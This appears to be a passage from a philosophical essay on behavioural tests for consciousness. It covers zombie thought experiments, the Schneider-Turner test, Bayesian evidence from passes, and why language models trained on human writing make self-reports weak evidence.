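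The fourth premise is also disputable. Once researchers have matched reports with brain activity in many ordinary people, they might reasonably use the brain activity as evidence when reports are missing or doubtful. But that wouldn't settle what to conclude about a feedforward brain, which differs from every brain in the original sample.

Doerig and colleagues thought that functionalist theories avoid the problem, because unfolding a network doesn't change its function. Ganesh's *No Substitute for Functionalism* (2020) likewise argues that no substitutions exist for a broad class of functionalist theories. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) disagrees, arguing that one can always replace a program with another that computes the same function, and that this falsifies any theory that implies the two differ in consciousness.

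A functionalist's verdict depends on what she counts as a system's function. If she counts only inputs and outputs, the two programs have the same function, so she must give both the same verdict. But then, if she treats a person as conscious, she must also treat Block's machine as conscious when it gives the same answers. If she also counts inner steps, such as making information available to many processes at once, she can exclude Block's machine, but substitutions are again a problem for her.

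In the unfolding argument, a feedforward copy of a brain would match the original on every behavioural test, whereas Floridi's three zombies who count voices match a conscious player only on one test with one deal of tablets. Floridi stipulates that his zombies have no experience, but nobody knows whether the copy would have any, so the argument doesn't supply another example of a non-conscious system that passes. Still, anyone who calls the copy non-conscious can't cite its behaviour as evidence.

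### Words that zombies might not invent

Floridi's test uses a report about a tablet, but other tests use what candidates say about consciousness itself. In 1994 the philosopher Todd Moody proposed that visitors could recognise a planet of zombies by its language. He agreed that a zombie who grew up among us could learn to talk about dreams and pain as fluently as anyone. But he thought zombies who had never met conscious beings would not invent the words, because they would have no such experiences to name. Their mathematics and natural science might be much like ours, but visitors would notice that they had no philosophy of mind.

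Grouping zombies together therefore helps them pass the guard's test, because they can use one another's voices, but makes them easier to detect on Moody's planet. A community made up entirely of zombies has no conscious people to copy, whereas a single zombie living among people does.

Flanagan and Polger (1995), in *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness*, reply that zombies could invent words like "seeing" and "dreams" for purposes of their own. Zombies that often walked into trees might shout warnings to make one another turn, and start to call having one's eyes pointed in the right direction "seeing". If their speech centres sometimes stayed active while they recharged at night, they might report the resulting stories in the morning and call them "dreams". These reports might even be useful, since they could indicate how well a zombie had recharged.

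Flanagan and Polger think the zombies could become philosophers too. People wonder whether what looks red to one person looks green to another. A zombie could have two crossed connections. Green light would put it into the state that normally makes zombies say "red", but in this zombie that state would produce the word "green". It would name every colour correctly, and other zombies could wonder whether any of them was wired that way. David Chalmers also thinks it isn't hard to conceive of a zombie that talks about consciousness. He told the podcaster Sam Harris, who had been talking about consciousness, that he could entertain the idea that Harris was a zombie.

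These replies are about what is possible. Flanagan and Polger concede that zombies would be extremely unlikely to develop such a vocabulary, which is enough for a tester, because *q* has to be small but does not have to be zero. Their examples do suggest that words like "seeing" and "dreaming" are weak evidence, since they would be useful even to beings without experience. A tester should give them less weight than a question with no obvious practical use, such as why experience exists at all.

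The test Susan Schneider developed with Edwin Turner applies a similar idea to a single machine. The testers keep the machine from learning what people think about consciousness, then talk to it about ideas such as ghosts, reincarnation and body swapping. If it grasps them readily, Schneider takes this as a sign that it knows conscious experience first-hand.

Joel Frohlich, a neuroscientist writing in Nautilus, suggests asking an isolated machine, "What if my red is your blue?" A machine that replied by asking whether its red might be his hamburger would not have understood the question. He claims that a zombie could not come up with a question like his unless it had heard it somewhere or produced it at random. Moody held a similar view about communities of zombies.

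In the Nautilus article *This Test for Machine Consciousness Has an Audience Problem*, David Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel ask whom Schneider's test would convince. People who think consciousness requires a biological brain will regard a pass as just an impressive performance, while those who readily credit sophisticated machines with consciousness don't need the test. It is useful only to someone who doubts that a fluent machine is conscious but would change their mind if it discussed ideas such as the soul well.

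One can restate part of this objection in terms of priors. Suppose a conscious candidate is eighteen times as likely to pass as a non-conscious one, as in the top row of the table. After one pass, someone who was 50 per cent confident that the candidate was conscious should be 95 per cent confident, but someone who started at 1 per cent should reach only about 15. More passes would eventually persuade the second person, provided each was fresh evidence. The committed sceptic may also reject the factor of eighteen, because he thinks every machine that passes is non-conscious. In that case, no number of passes would persuade him.

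### Machines that have read what we wrote

Large language models are trained on enormous amounts of human writing, much of it by people describing their thoughts and feelings. Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, point out that a model's reports about itself could easily result from training it to give the expected responses. In the example, training on human reports raises *q*, because a non-conscious model may do as well on the test as a conscious one by using what it learnt from conscious people's writing.

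Palminteri and Wu nevertheless defend relying on behaviour. They argue that we attribute consciousness to other people because it best explains their behaviour, without checking which computations their brains perform, and that demanding particular computations from machines would therefore be a double standard. They add that researchers who look for those computations must assume they already know the right theory. They expect evidence to accumulate from many kinds of behaviour rather than come from a single decisive test. They think current language models are probably not conscious in the richer sense.

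They write their rule as *P*(*Z*|*X*) ∝ *P*(*X*|*Z*)*P*(*Z*), where *Z* is consciousness, *X* is the behaviour and ∝ means "is proportional to". To turn this into a probability, we also need to know how likely the behaviour is without consciousness. The formula leaves out this term, which matters most for imitators. We have no reason to think it is high for other people, since nobody trained them on millions of reports by conscious beings to produce similar ones. Asking for better evidence from a trained imitator therefore needn't be a double standard.

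A tester could check whether a candidate's later behaviour fits its words. Suppose a fire breaks out after the tablet test. A prisoner who has worked out that he can speak should shout for help, and one who has worked out that he is mute should bang on the door. If the guard had dealt the tablets at random, zombies who only counted voices would do badly because they wouldn't know which of them could shout, though each could get around this by both shouting and banging. A tester could also check whether a language model that reports a preference acts on it in an unrelated task weeks later. This would catch a system that had learnt only to say the right thing. But people's actions usually fit their words in the texts that models learn from, so a good imitator might reproduce that fit too.

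Candidates that don't talk can be tested only by what they do. Many scientists think an animal has feelings if it keeps returning to a place where it received a drug such as cocaine or morphine, which gives pleasure but no nourishment. Solms and colleagues show that a simple artificial agent that has to balance three needs in a virtual world can behave similarly. They say they judge whether it has feelings by its structure and function, rather than by this behaviour. They think the agent's way of ranking its needs under uncertainty may amount to feeling, but a reader who doubts their theory will see only another way to produce the behaviour without experience.

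A tester can also calibrate a method on cases where the answer is known. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) check their model on a human and a thermostat, and it gives sensible results for both. The model combines evidence at five levels, from behaviour through computation and causal structure to the organism and its environment. It weights each level by how likely the user thinks that level is to be the one that matters for consciousness. For current language models, the results range from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how the user weights the levels and reads the evidence. Chandaria and colleagues stress that this range shows how sensitive the model is to its assumptions and is not a measurement.

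Almost any method would classify a thermostat correctly. To estimate *q* for the tablet test, we would need candidates that talk and reason well but that everybody agrees are not conscious, and there are none.

The nearest substitute may be unconscious processing in people. In an experiment that Doerig and colleagues describe, people are briefly shown an arrow, then a second one so soon afterwards that they don't see the first. They still respond faster when both arrows point the same way. A tester could mask a player's voice with noise, numb his throat, and see whether he still identified his tablet more often than chance while reporting that he had heard nothing. If he did, passing would not require a conscious experience of speaking. However, only that one process would be unconscious, and the player would still be a conscious person.

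### Making a pass harder to get

Several changes would make the tablet test harder to pass by coordination or imitation. Most of them would also fail some conscious candidates.

| Change | What it hinders | Conscious candidates it may exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Deal tablets at random and take final answers by button | counting voices, always answering "innocuous" | few, apart from people who can't press a button |
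| Use separate cells and play decoy voices in each | pooling answers, answering for a neighbour | people who have trouble recognising their own voice |
| Change the drug, the question and the means of answering without warning | memorised performances, programs written for one game | small children, people with dementia, people who are bad at riddles |
| Ask for an explanation | lucky guesses | people who reason well but explain badly |
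| Set a time limit | whispered messages, searches through long lists | slow thinkers |
| Keep candidates from human talk about consciousness | repeating what people have written | practically every human adult |
| Check later behaviour against the answer | scripts that end with the test | people with severe memory loss |

If the players are in separate cells, the test needs decoy voices, because a zombie alone in its cell could otherwise pass by counting the voices it hears and finding only one. If loudspeakers play other voices saying "Heaven knows" at random moments, counting no longer works, and the player has to pick out its own voice.

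Of these improvements, using random tablets and buttons has the smallest drawback, since it excludes almost nobody who could have played before. Asking for an explanation works against a parrot but hardly at all against a language model, which can explain an answer as fluently as it gives one. The ban on human talk matters only for tests like Schneider's, because a player can win the tablet test without mentioning consciousness. It would exclude nearly everyone we are sure is conscious, so nobody could estimate how often conscious candidates pass under it.

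A change that fails some conscious candidates can still make a pass better evidence of consciousness, as long as it fails a larger proportion of the non-conscious ones. In the row of the first table where half the non-conscious candidates are coordinated or purpose-built, a pass gives a 65 per cent probability that the candidate is conscious. If stricter rules reduced the pass rate from 0.9 to 0.3 for conscious candidates and from 0.48 to 0.02 for non-conscious ones, a pass would give 94 per cent. But a failure would be weaker evidence against consciousness, lowering the probability only to 42 per cent instead of 16.

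A single zombie with a general way of tagging its own actions could still pass despite the changes in the table. It can pick out its voice among decoys, adapt when the guard switches to raised arms, and act later on what it has learnt. If a candidate passes the stricter test, the guard has good evidence that it can identify its own actions and reason from them. But he has no more reason than before to think this ability comes with conscious experience, because the stricter rules only remove other ways of passing.

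He could open the door and see whether one player or three had produced the answers, and with better instruments he could trace how each player recognised its voice. But he would have to decide which inner arrangements matter for consciousness. If he accepted only those found in human brains, he would judge Block's Martians not to be conscious.
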